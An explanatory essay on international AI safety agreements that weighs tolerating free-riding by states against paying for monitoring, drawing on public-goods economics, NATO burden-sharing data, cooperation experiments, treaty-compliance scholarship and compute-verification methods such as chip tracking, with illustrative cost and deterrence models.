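# Tolerating free-riding or paying for monitoring in international AI governance

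## What do free-riding and monitoring mean in an international AI agreement?

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared effort while contributing less than one's share. The problem arises in any agreement under which states promise to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer, because the safety that one state pays for also protects its neighbours. Members can tolerate some free-riding, or they can pay for monitoring (inspectors, satellite analysis, registers of chips) to detect and deter it.

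Suppose ten states sign an agreement in which each promises to put a fixed sum into AI safety research every year and to keep training runs on its territory below a fixed size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Two states then fall short. The other eight can tell that the totals do not add up, but not which members are responsible or how much is missing. To find out, they would have to spend money on auditors and inspectors that could otherwise fund the research. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on which promise the two states broke. If they underpaid, everyone gets less research, but a single oversized training run could bring about the danger that the other eight accepted limits to avoid.

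### Why each state would rather the others paid

Much of what such an agreement produces is what economists call a public good. It is non-rival, meaning one party's use leaves no less for the others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop those who don't contribute from benefiting. Whiteside (2009) gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light helps every ship that passes.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the concept to AI and draws on lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. It distinguishes public goods from three other kinds. An oil reserve that straddles a border is a private good, both rival and excludable. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because anyone can fish them and each catch leaves fewer fish for others. A satellite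 network is a club good because its operator can exclude people who don't pay, and an additional user takes nothing from the others. A stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war are global public goods, and Blomquist and colleagues ask how far AI safety is one too.

In *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Cullity sets out three conditions under which a member of a group may have an incentive to leave the work to others. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution; and one member's decision has little effect on how much the rest contribute. All three can hold for a research fund. If ten states fund it equally, a state that withholds its share keeps its money and still receives the findings that the other nine pay for. Monitoring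 can change the third condition, because if the other nine see the missing payment and cut their own in response, the state that withheld also loses some of the benefit of their contributions.

Free-riding differs from racing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reserves the term "race dynamics" for cases in which competitive pressure directly undermines safety. A state that underpays for research doesn't mind if the others pay in full, while a state that secretly trains a forbidden model probably wants a lead over them. A state can also have both motives. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hold back on safety spending because they fear a rival will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated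 than if both defected.

### Which parts of AI safety fit the definition

According to Blomquist and colleagues, the knowledge that safety research produces often fits the definition of a public good well, as do safety protocols and organisational practices such as incident response procedures. A laboratory that finds a better way to test a model's robustness loses nothing when a second laboratory adopts it. Patents and trade secrets may hold the method back for a time, but researchers in the field tend to publish openly, so it tends to spread. Computing hardware, research money and specialised staff do not fit the definition. A chip that is running one experiment cannot run another, and its owner can deny others access to it. Safety research therefore has private, costly inputs and many outputs that are open to all, which are the usual conditions for free-riding.

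A complication is that some safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues list work that states could share without much worry on this score:

- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output
- testing protocols
- documentation standards and plans for handling incidents
- transparency tools for auditors
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

The paper treats other work as tightly coupled to capability: technical research on alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend), evaluations that themselves need sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements, and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that people cannot check unaided). The boundary is not firm even within the paper. It cites interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as an example of research that might enable riskier applications, but later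 includes it among the tools that states could credibly separate from capability.

A state that withholds its alignment results may be saving effort or refusing to help a competitor, and each would need a different remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, is more optimistic about part of the field. It argues that certain safety advances give little competitive edge and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Its examples are some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, which mostly resemble the separable work on the list above. The comparison does not show whether rivals would share the rest of their safety research.

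The promise to limit training runs is a different sort of contribution from the research fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates cases in which people must contribute resources, as with the fund, from cases in which they must restrain themselves, as with pollution or the training limit. Restraint lowers the risk for every country, including non-members, but each state that limits its training gives up a more capable model that it could have kept for its own use.

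It is also not obvious what each state's share should be, and until an agreement sets the shares, nobody can tell which states have fallen short. A country with no large data centres can comply with a training limit without effort, and most of the risk comes from a handful of countries. Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of a global public good can dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and their governments. They note that climate negotiators had a similar difficulty with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

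### Three forms of free-riding

Under-contribution means giving less money, research or restraint than agreed, whether openly or not. If a parliament publicly cuts its research budget, the other members can learn of it without inspectors. Monitoring helps when the shortfall is hidden, and it is easy when the contribution is money. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that agreements to pool resources can be verified with existing methods, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pool. Work done in a state's own laboratories is harder to assess. An auditor would have to decide whether a project was safety research at all, and Blomquist and colleagues describe "safety-washing", in which developers use the language of safety to describe advances in capability.

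Secret violation is joining an agreement and covertly breaking its limits. The other members depend almost entirely on monitoring to detect it, since the violator has every reason to conceal what it does and will report that it is complying. Harack and colleagues found in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations inside one another's data centres, but thought that about five years of serious effort would make this possible. In the ten-state case, the members could check the research payments now but would have to build much of the apparatus for checking the training limit.

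Monitoring does least about free-riding by states that stay outside the agreement. An outsider benefits from the lower risk and the published research, but it has promised nothing, so there is no breach to find. Members may still want to watch its data centres for their own planning. *A Theory of International Co-operation*, a formal study of self-enforcing treaties, concludes that how much cooperation states can sustain does not depend on whether they obey treaties out of an internalised norm or only under threat of sanctions. If that is right, better compliance among members will not by itself bring in the states that gain from staying out.

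The one exception is that credible monitoring could bring in states that stay outside out of distrust. Harack and colleagues observe that in many cases a state would not want to bind itself unless its counterparts were similarly bound. If an outsider simply prefers not to contribute, excluding it from something it wants is more promising. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of de Neufville's paper with Seth Baum, notes that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rival, because its suppliers can reserve it for those who have paid. Members could do this with some of their safety tools, though it would leave outsiders less safe. They could also reserve access to computing power, which is excludable but rival.

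### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information on what states and developers do. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party complies, and enforcement is what the other parties do once they have found a violation. For example, photographing a new cooling plant by satellite is monitoring. Concluding that the building beside it holds more chips than its government declared is verification. If the other members then stopped selling chips to that government, that would be enforcement.

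Usage of the term "monitoring" varies. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, and they include monitoring and reporting in it. It helps to separate collecting information from judging compliance, because good information may not show whether a state has complied. For example, electricity records might show a steady load of ten megawatts at a site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw power in this way, as data centres do.

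States can collect some information without the inspected state's cooperation, using satellites and other intelligence known as national technical means. Other information, such as an inspector's count of the chips inside a building, requires the inspected state to grant access. A third source is the developer's own report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the Board's view and not the UN's, does not accept such reports as a substitute for outside checks. In the Board's view, verification also benefits honest parties by letting them demonstrate their compliance. In the ten-state case, that would clear eight members of suspicion.

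An agreement needs a separate provision for enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten examine in detail how states might find hidden chips, but leave open what response would deter a violator. Without a response, a state that expects to be detected still has little reason to comply. Some proposed hardware would combine detection and enforcement. A chip with a remote kill switch, or with a cap on how fast it can exchange data with other chips, would directly restrict a violation as well as reveal it.

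### Why chips are easier to observe than algorithms or data

Most proposals for monitoring AI focus on compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. The basic unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or data centre works. A small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running for longer.

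A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rules apply. Negotiators can set it as a total number of operations, which limits a training run, or as operations per second, which limits a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with explicit figures, which would ban training above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Analysts compare facilities that contain different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly ten megawatts.

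The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for governing AI through compute. Advanced AI requires it. Outsiders can detect the buildings that house large amounts of it, its owners can deny it to others, and inspectors can measure it. Its production is also concentrated in very few companies, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties. For example, anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can make another without any change visible from outside the building.

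Monitors can count AI chips at the source because production is concentrated in a few companies. Besides TSMC, the supply depends on three producers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered facility. For existing chips, they rely on figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Its search for buildings covered only large sites, and it describes its database as mostly American so far.

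Large data centres are easy to spot mainly because of their cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers that few buildings of that size have. A facility with a tenth of that capacity can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundredth fits inside a 12-metre container. One classifier that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a general detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But states may also hide facilities better than these figures imply, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in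 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips rather than trying to spot rogue data centres.

A satellite image can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it could use, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one. Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods of limited use for this reason. They look instead to devices on the chips, or on the network cables between them, that would let a government demonstrate what its data centres have computed without revealing the contents. The eight compliant states could not install these devices in a rival's data centre without its consent, so to check the training limit they would need the cooperation of the two members that have broken their promises.

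## How much free-riding can an agreement survive?

How much free-riding an agreement can survive depends mainly on how its members' contributions combine. If ten states contribute equally to a research fund and two stop paying, the fund still receives 80% of its money. If ten states each hold a copy of the same dangerous model and two guard it badly, the model may be stolen however well the other eight guard their copies.

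### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists long assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other possibilities. If five states contribute the amounts x₁ to x₅, and X is the amount of the good that all of them enjoy, the three rules are:

- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅
- weakest link: X = the smallest of the five contributions
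- best shot: X = the largest of the five contributions

A research fund roughly follows the sum rule. Containing a dangerous system is closer to the weakest-link rule, because a thief who wants a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) will go for the worst-guarded copy and needs only one. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one country can cross any border.

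The best-shot rule fits a safety breakthrough that one state makes and publishes. Blomquist and colleagues suggest two examples, formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, and techniques for making models more robust. Once one state has published such a method, the other four don't need to find it themselves. But a state that doesn't use the method leaves its own systems as dangerous as before.

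In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in a similar way and adds two categories, mutual restraint and coordination. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applies Barrett's scheme to AI. He classes the technical problem of controlling a very capable system as a single best effort, like defending the Earth against an asteroid, and expects that governments would seriously attempt it if they were not racing each other. His example of mutual restraint is governments refraining from using such a system solely for their own country's benefit. The table gives Barrett's view of each category, with an AI example added.

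| Category | What supply depends on | Is enforcement hard? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort | Not normally | A published method for controlling AI systems |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Yes, unless provision requires only coordination | Guarding copies of a dangerous model |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort | Yes | A research fund |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Yes | A limit on training runs |
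| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | No, but enough must take part | A common format for incident reports |

The rule also affects how tempting free-riding is. Suppose that each of five states values a first unit of safety at 3 and a second at 1, and that each unit costs its buyer 2. Under the sum rule, one state buys the first unit and then everyone stops, because a second unit would cost its buyer 2 and bring it only 1, even though it would be worth 5 to the five states together. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody has any safety until all five have bought a unit. A state that expects the other four to buy therefore gains 3 by spending 2, and has no reason to free-ride. Under the best-shot rule, one state again buys a single unit, but raising the level is even harder for the others, because one of them would have to buy two units itself, at a cost of 4, to raise it by one.

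Hirshleifer reached the same conclusion in general terms, arguing that under-provision tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods than it is under the sum rule. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in laboratory games and found strong support for it.

This is reassuring about weakest-link goods only if every state values the good at more than its cost. If one of the five values the first unit at 1, it buys nothing, and the other four then have no reason to buy either. The same happens if the states doubt one another. Barrett also thinks some weakest-link cases need cost sharing. If a state guards its models badly because it lacks money or trained staff, paying for better security may achieve more than inspecting the state.

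### Five states, one of which cuts corners

Suppose five states develop advanced AI, and each runs a 0.5% risk per year of a serious accident whose effects cross borders. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. If one of the five neglects safety and runs a 5% risk instead, the combined chance rises to 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.95), or about 6.9%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident rises from 22% to 51%.

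The other four states can't make up for this by being more careful. Even if they eliminated their own risk, the remaining 5% would be twice the original total. By contrast, if the five had each been paying $20 million a year into a research fund and the same state defaulted, the fund would still receive $80 million a year. The others could restore the full amount by each paying $5 million more.

The safety agreement keeps most of its benefit even if one state defects. Suppose that without an agreement all five states would run the 5% risk, so the yearly chance of an accident would be 22.6%. Full compliance lowers that chance by about 20 percentage points, and compliance by four of the five states lowers it by nearly 16. The agreement therefore keeps 78% of its full benefit, almost the same proportion as the research fund keeps.

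The two cases give such similar results because the combined risk from small independent risks is nearly their sum, which puts the accident example somewhere between the sum and weakest-link rules. For the same reason, the compliant states keep most of their incentive to comply. A state that reduces its own risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers the combined risk by 0.098 points if everyone else complies, and by 0.094 points if one of the others is running a 5% risk. In the stolen-model example, by contrast, the other states have little reason to pay for good security once thieves have one copy.

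The four compliant states might reasonably keep the agreement but refuse to accept the violation. A yearly risk of 6.9% is much lower than 22.6%, but it may be far higher than any of them expected when they signed.

### Why large states may carry small ones

Members may also tolerate a shortfall because one of them gains enough from the public good to provide it alone. Blomquist and colleagues take up the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and stake in a public good to provide it whatever the others do. They suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety this way while pursuing their own interests, although uncoordinated decisions by those powers could also contribute to a race.

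Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this to international organisations. In their example, two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each buy defence until another unit is worth no more to them than it costs. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 4. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis's 10 units protect both. Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought, so it buys none.

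The real outcome should be less lopsided, because free protection in effect makes a state richer, and it may spend part of the gain on more defence. But Olson and Zeckhauser show that the larger ally will normally still bear more than its share. The alliance will also have too little defence overall, because each ally stops buying when its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost. The best amount for the alliance is where the allies' combined benefit from one more unit equals the cost.

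They tested the theory on the 14 NATO members for which they had figures for 1964. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence. Britain spent 7.0%, Belgium 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, which was significant at the 5% level and persisted when they controlled for income per person. Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7%, but it was then fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation is about 0.73.

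These figures cover 14 countries in a single year, and NATO's spending in the decades after 1967 shows little sign of the same pattern. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory allows for this. They note that when forces also serve a country's own purposes, as Portugal's did, the country has more reason to pay for them and the burden becomes less uneven. They also expect the disproportion to vanish in times of extreme danger. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more allied strength to rely on.

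The theory fits a safety research fund fairly well. A state with a large AI industry might pay for most of the research because it needs the results, and it would lose little by letting small members underpay. It would also have trouble making them pay. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a large ally can't credibly threaten to stop contributing, since it would lose the most.

The argument is much weaker when the problem is what a small state does rather than what it fails to pay. Luxembourg's low defence spending took very little away from NATO, but a country of that size could host a large data centre. In the example above, if a sixth state stays outside the agreement and develops no advanced AI, the combined risk remains 2.5%. If it hosts a single careless developer with a 5% risk, the total rises to 7.4%. Even a non-party with a small population and economy is therefore dangerous if it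 has enough computing capacity to cause the harm that the members are trying to prevent.

The agreement itself could make outsiders more important by driving developers to places with looser rules, which Blomquist and colleagues warn of as "regulatory flight". Better algorithms could also do so. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that algorithmic progress will greatly increase what developers can do with a given amount of compute. An outsider with too few chips to matter today might then have enough in a few years.

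### Do tolerated shortfalls spread?

The analysis so far assumes that compliant states keep contributing the same amount when others free-ride. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, when one ally gives less, the others tend to give more because the good has become scarcer. But people often contribute less when they see others holding back. If states do the same, a shortfall that would be harmless on its own could cause the whole fund to collapse.

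The evidence on people comes largely from public-goods games. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. For every token someone put into a common project, each member of the group received 0.4 tokens. The group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor lost a net 0.6. The students stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, and the rules gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully.

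Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% raised their contributions along with the others' up to a point and then reduced them. Many of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, which helps explain why contributions in repeated games usually decline.

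This could happen quickly in the ten-state research fund. Suppose two states pay nothing and each of the remaining eight pays the average of what the other nine paid the year before. The eight states' contributions would fall to 78% of the promised amount in the next year and to 28% after five years. With one defaulter among 20 states, the rest would still be paying 76% after five years. So the proportion of defaulters matters more than their number, and contributions decline only if the other states can see the shortfall.

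Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), tested whether punishment could prevent the decline. Groups of four played a game with the same payoffs for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, players saw each member's contribution and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 38% of the tokens without punishment and 85% with it. In the last round, it was 16% without punishment and 91% with it. Among players who changed groups every round, the average was 19% without punishment and 58% with it. Punishing someone cost these players money and could bring them no later reward, so purely selfish players would not have done it.

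States have the same incentive to free-ride as these students, and they deal with the same partners year after year, as the groups that stayed together did. Governments also have to justify their payments at home, which is hard when other states openly fail to contribute.

However, the students all had the same number of tokens and none gained enough from the project to fund it alone, so the experiments leave out the large beneficiary on which Olson and Zeckhauser's argument rests. Students could also punish each other by spending a few tokens, while a state that punishes another may risk a trade dispute. Finally, the experimenters showed everyone's exact contribution. Members of an AI agreement would have to pay for monitoring to get this information. The results make it plausible that visible shortfalls in a fund among roughly equal states would spread, but they don't show how fast. The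 example of NATO in 1964 suggests that an alliance with one dominant member can survive many members under-contributing for years.

### What high compliance shows

Legal scholars have reached a more optimistic view by looking at actual treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their agreements most of the time, and that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on the interests it protects and can change over time. They thought that people overestimate the free-rider problem and cited Olson's point that those who gain enough will keep contributing. But they accepted that a treaty might collapse if violations passed a critical mass or if a major party broke it on a large scale.

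On this view, most violations come from ambiguous treaty language, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments can't control. The remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly and of doubtful legitimacy, since only major powers can impose them alone. They expected transparency to deter deliberate cheating even without sanctions, because governments can expect to gain less from a violation that others are likely to discover.

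Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what it proves. In their analogy, a school district cuts its orchestra's rehearsals by 75%, and a school board member hears no more mistakes at its concerts than at a neighbouring district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones that are easy for them to keep.

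Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each can punish cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. Two periods of suspension are enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. Deeper cuts make cheating more attractive, so they need longer suspensions. With the values they chose, even a permanent suspension can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

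Their evidence comes mostly from arms control and trade. SALT II, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They also regard the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as shallow. As world trade commitments deepened, enforcement also became stronger. The trading system before the World Trade Organization (WTO) had authorised sanctions only once, and the WTO made authorisation almost automatic.

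The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was a deep agreement that its parties seriously violated. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed closer to 36,000. Neither ambiguity nor a lack of capacity explains the oversized ships. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. According to historians whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

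Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions, including START, which cut American and Soviet nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. They doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet Union was changing so fast that it might have disarmed anyway. But nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a critic could say the same of almost any deep agreement. Shallow agreements can also be useful. Downs and colleagues don't object to them in themselves, and the parties may be able to deepen them later.

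Still, the selection argument is hard to dismiss for AI. If states set a limit on training runs just above what their developers already planned, nearly all of them would comply with almost no monitoring, and the limit would change very little. Compliance with such a limit, or with promises to share incident reports, would be weak evidence that states would keep a limit that forced them to give up a valuable model. The managerial approach of Chayes and Chayes is better suited to reporting duties and research commitments, where a member that falls short may well need help.

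### How certain must a verifier be?

Arms controllers have long accepted that some violations will go undetected. When the Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. By this standard, a few hidden missiles may be tolerable if the other side has thousands, but detecting a large violation too late is a failure. A later section covers how long others have to respond to an AI violation and what a violator could gain in the meantime.

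In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. This makes sense if small violations can accumulate or encourage others to cheat, as the experiments on conditional cooperation suggest they might.

To apply Nitze's standard to AI, states would have to decide what counts as a significant violation. Proposals for a ban set limits on training compute that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would exceed the lower limit in about three days but would need nearly eight years to reach the higher one, assuming each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A site ten times as large would reach the higher limit in under ten months. Exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily give a state a dangerous capability, so a low limit can leave a margin of safety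 in which small violations do little harm.

Harack and colleagues consider how certain a verifier must be of another state's compliance. They imagine a system that perfectly verifies 80% of a state's computing hardware and ask how much the remaining 20% should worry the other side. They give no general answer because it depends on why the parties wanted the agreement. They say no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, though the INF Treaty came fairly close after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of activity. AI negotiators could combine several verification methods and adjust the intensity of each to reach the certainty they need, at least for checks on hardware. Harack and colleagues expect less from checks on the work of researchers and other staff, because oversight of people doesn't scale as well.

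How much the missing 20% matters depends on what a state has promised. If it has promised to devote its hardware to shared safety research, the others lose at most a fifth of what it promised. If it has promised not to train models above a certain size, the number of unseen chips matters more than the percentage. A state with two million H100-equivalents would have 400,000 unseen, which at the rate assumed above could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten weeks. A state with 20,000 would have 4,000 unseen, which would need about 20 years. The unseen chips would still be a concern if they were scattered over many small sites, since Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across such sites with little loss of efficiency.

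## How much monitoring is worth paying for?

Members of an AI agreement should pay for monitoring until one more dollar of it would prevent only a dollar of harm. This rule comes from the economics of law enforcement, and it normally leaves some violations in place. In *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit. He looked for the policy that minimised the sum of the damage from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), Stigler (1974) argued that a society has to forgo complete enforcement because enforcement is costly. For example, few taxpayers would want to fund enough police to identify almost every speeding car.

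Under Stigler's rule, the other possible uses of the money also matter. For an AI agreement, another $1 billion of inspections is worth funding only if it would reduce harm by at least as much as $1 billion of safety research.

### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose free-riding would cost the members D a year if nobody monitored it. Spending M a year on monitoring reduces that loss to D·exp(−M/k), where k measures how expensive detection is. Each additional k of annual spending cuts the remaining loss by 63%. Returns diminish, which seems reasonable because inspectors would visit the most suspicious sites first.

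Take D = $10 billion and k = $2 billion. The first billion of monitoring prevents $3.9 billion of harm, the second $2.4 billion, the third $1.4 billion and the fourth only $0.9 billion. The members should therefore stop somewhere early in the fourth billion. In general, their total cost is M + D·exp(−M/k), which is lowest when

M* = k·ln(D/k)

At this level of spending, the remaining loss is k, however large D is. If D is no larger than k, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm, so the members should spend nothing.

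Monitoring also has a set-up cost, F, which members must pay before the first inspection, for example to build a register of chips. If F is expressed as a yearly amount, the system is worth setting up only if D − k − k·ln(D/k) is greater than F. The table shows three cases, in billions of dollars a year.

| Case | D | k | Best spending, M* | Loss left | Total cost | Saving before F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
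| Serious harm, cheap detection | 10 | 2 | 3.22 | 2 | 5.22 | 4.78 |
| Serious harm, expensive detection | 10 | 5 | 3.47 | 5 | 8.47 | 1.53 |
| Modest harm, cheap detection | 3 | 2 | 0.81 | 2 | 2.81 | 0.19 |

When the harm is serious and detection is cheap, monitoring removes 80% of the loss and nearly halves the total cost. When detection is expensive, the members should spend slightly more on monitoring, even though this removes only half of the loss. The size of a monitoring budget is therefore a poor guide to how well an agreement is policed. When the harm is modest, monitoring saves the members only $190 million a year before set-up costs, so they might as well tolerate the free-riding.

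Suppose the system costs $10 billion to set up and lasts ten years, or $1 billion a year ignoring interest. It is then clearly worth having in the first row of the table, marginal in the second and a waste of money in the third. The first two rows also show that making detection cheaper, by reducing k from 5 to 2, would save the members another $3.25 billion a year, about twice what monitoring saves them at the higher price. This is a reason to fund research on verification before paying for many inspectors.

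The members also have to agree on what counts towards D. Becker subtracts the offender's own gain from the harm to everyone else. A state that trains a forbidden model might use it to develop medicines, and Becker's method would then make D smaller. Stigler doubted that societies give an arsonist or a murderer any credit for what they gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that more deterrence is called for if such gains are not counted. Stigler's objection seems right for a military advantage, since one member gains it at the others' expense. It is weaker for medicines that other countries could also use.

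### How states respond to the risk of detection

In the model above, monitoring stops a share of the harm but doesn't change how often states cheat. The main purpose of monitoring an agreement, however, is to change what states choose to do.

Suppose a state gains g if it cheats without detection and loses P if the others detect it, while complying leaves it with zero. If the detection probability is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)·g − p·P on average. The state does at least as well by complying when

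p ≥ g/(g + P)

The deterrence threshold is the probability of detection above which a state should expect to lose by cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general. If a state would gain 2 by cheating undetected and lose 3 if caught, for example, the threshold is 40%, so inspectors can miss most violations and still deter cheating.

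If all the states are identical, monitoring deters none of them until it reaches the threshold, and then it deters them all. Suppose the detection probability is 1 − exp(−M/k), the same formula that gave the share of harm stopped by monitoring in the earlier model, and k is again $2 billion. Raising spending from $1.00 billion to $1.02 billion then raises the detection probability from 39% to 40%, which is enough to go from deterring no states to deterring all of them. The members avoid the whole $10 billion loss for about a third of the $3.22 billion they would spend if states didn't respond to monitoring.

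If an inspection budget is only just large enough to deter cheating, a parliament that cuts it by 10% removes the deterrent altogether. Inspectors would still catch some violations, but many more states would attempt them than the parliament might expect from such a small cut.

States differ in how much they would gain from a violation. Polinsky and Shavell's basic model covers people whose gains from a harmful act vary, and a larger penalty deters more of them because it exceeds the gains of more people. A higher detection probability has the same effect. Suppose five states would each lose 4 if the others detected a violation, and would gain 1, 2, 4, 6 and 16 respectively if they did not. The detection probabilities above which these states are deterred are 20%, 33%, 50%, 60% and 80%. A system with a 55% detection probability therefore deters three of them. Raising the probability above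 60% would deter the fourth, and raising it above 80% would deter the fifth.

With many states, the response to monitoring would be smooth enough for the earlier cost model to be a fair approximation. Only a few states are important for advanced AI, so the response is more likely to come in large steps. The state with the most to gain may also have the most advanced developers, and its violations could do more damage than everyone else's combined. In that case, the members should set their monitoring by that state's threshold rather than the average.

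Monitoring can also help by reducing g, the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a well-designed agreement with verification would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. If a state's gain from cheating fell from 2 to 0.5 while its loss on detection stayed at 3, the probability of detection needed to deter it would fall from 40% to 14%. Restricting what a hidden site could achieve may therefore be worth as much as better methods of finding it.

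### Can penalties replace monitoring?

The deterrence threshold falls as P rises, so members could save money by inspecting less and punishing more. Stigler gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected punishment of $100. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance has the same expected value and needs far fewer police. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the expected punishment, and a larger punishment costs society little more, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous penalty.

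The table applies this to a state that would gain 2 from cheating, with k still at $2 billion.

| Loss if detected, P | Detection probability needed | Monitoring needed ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.22 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.02 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 18 | 10% | 0.21 |

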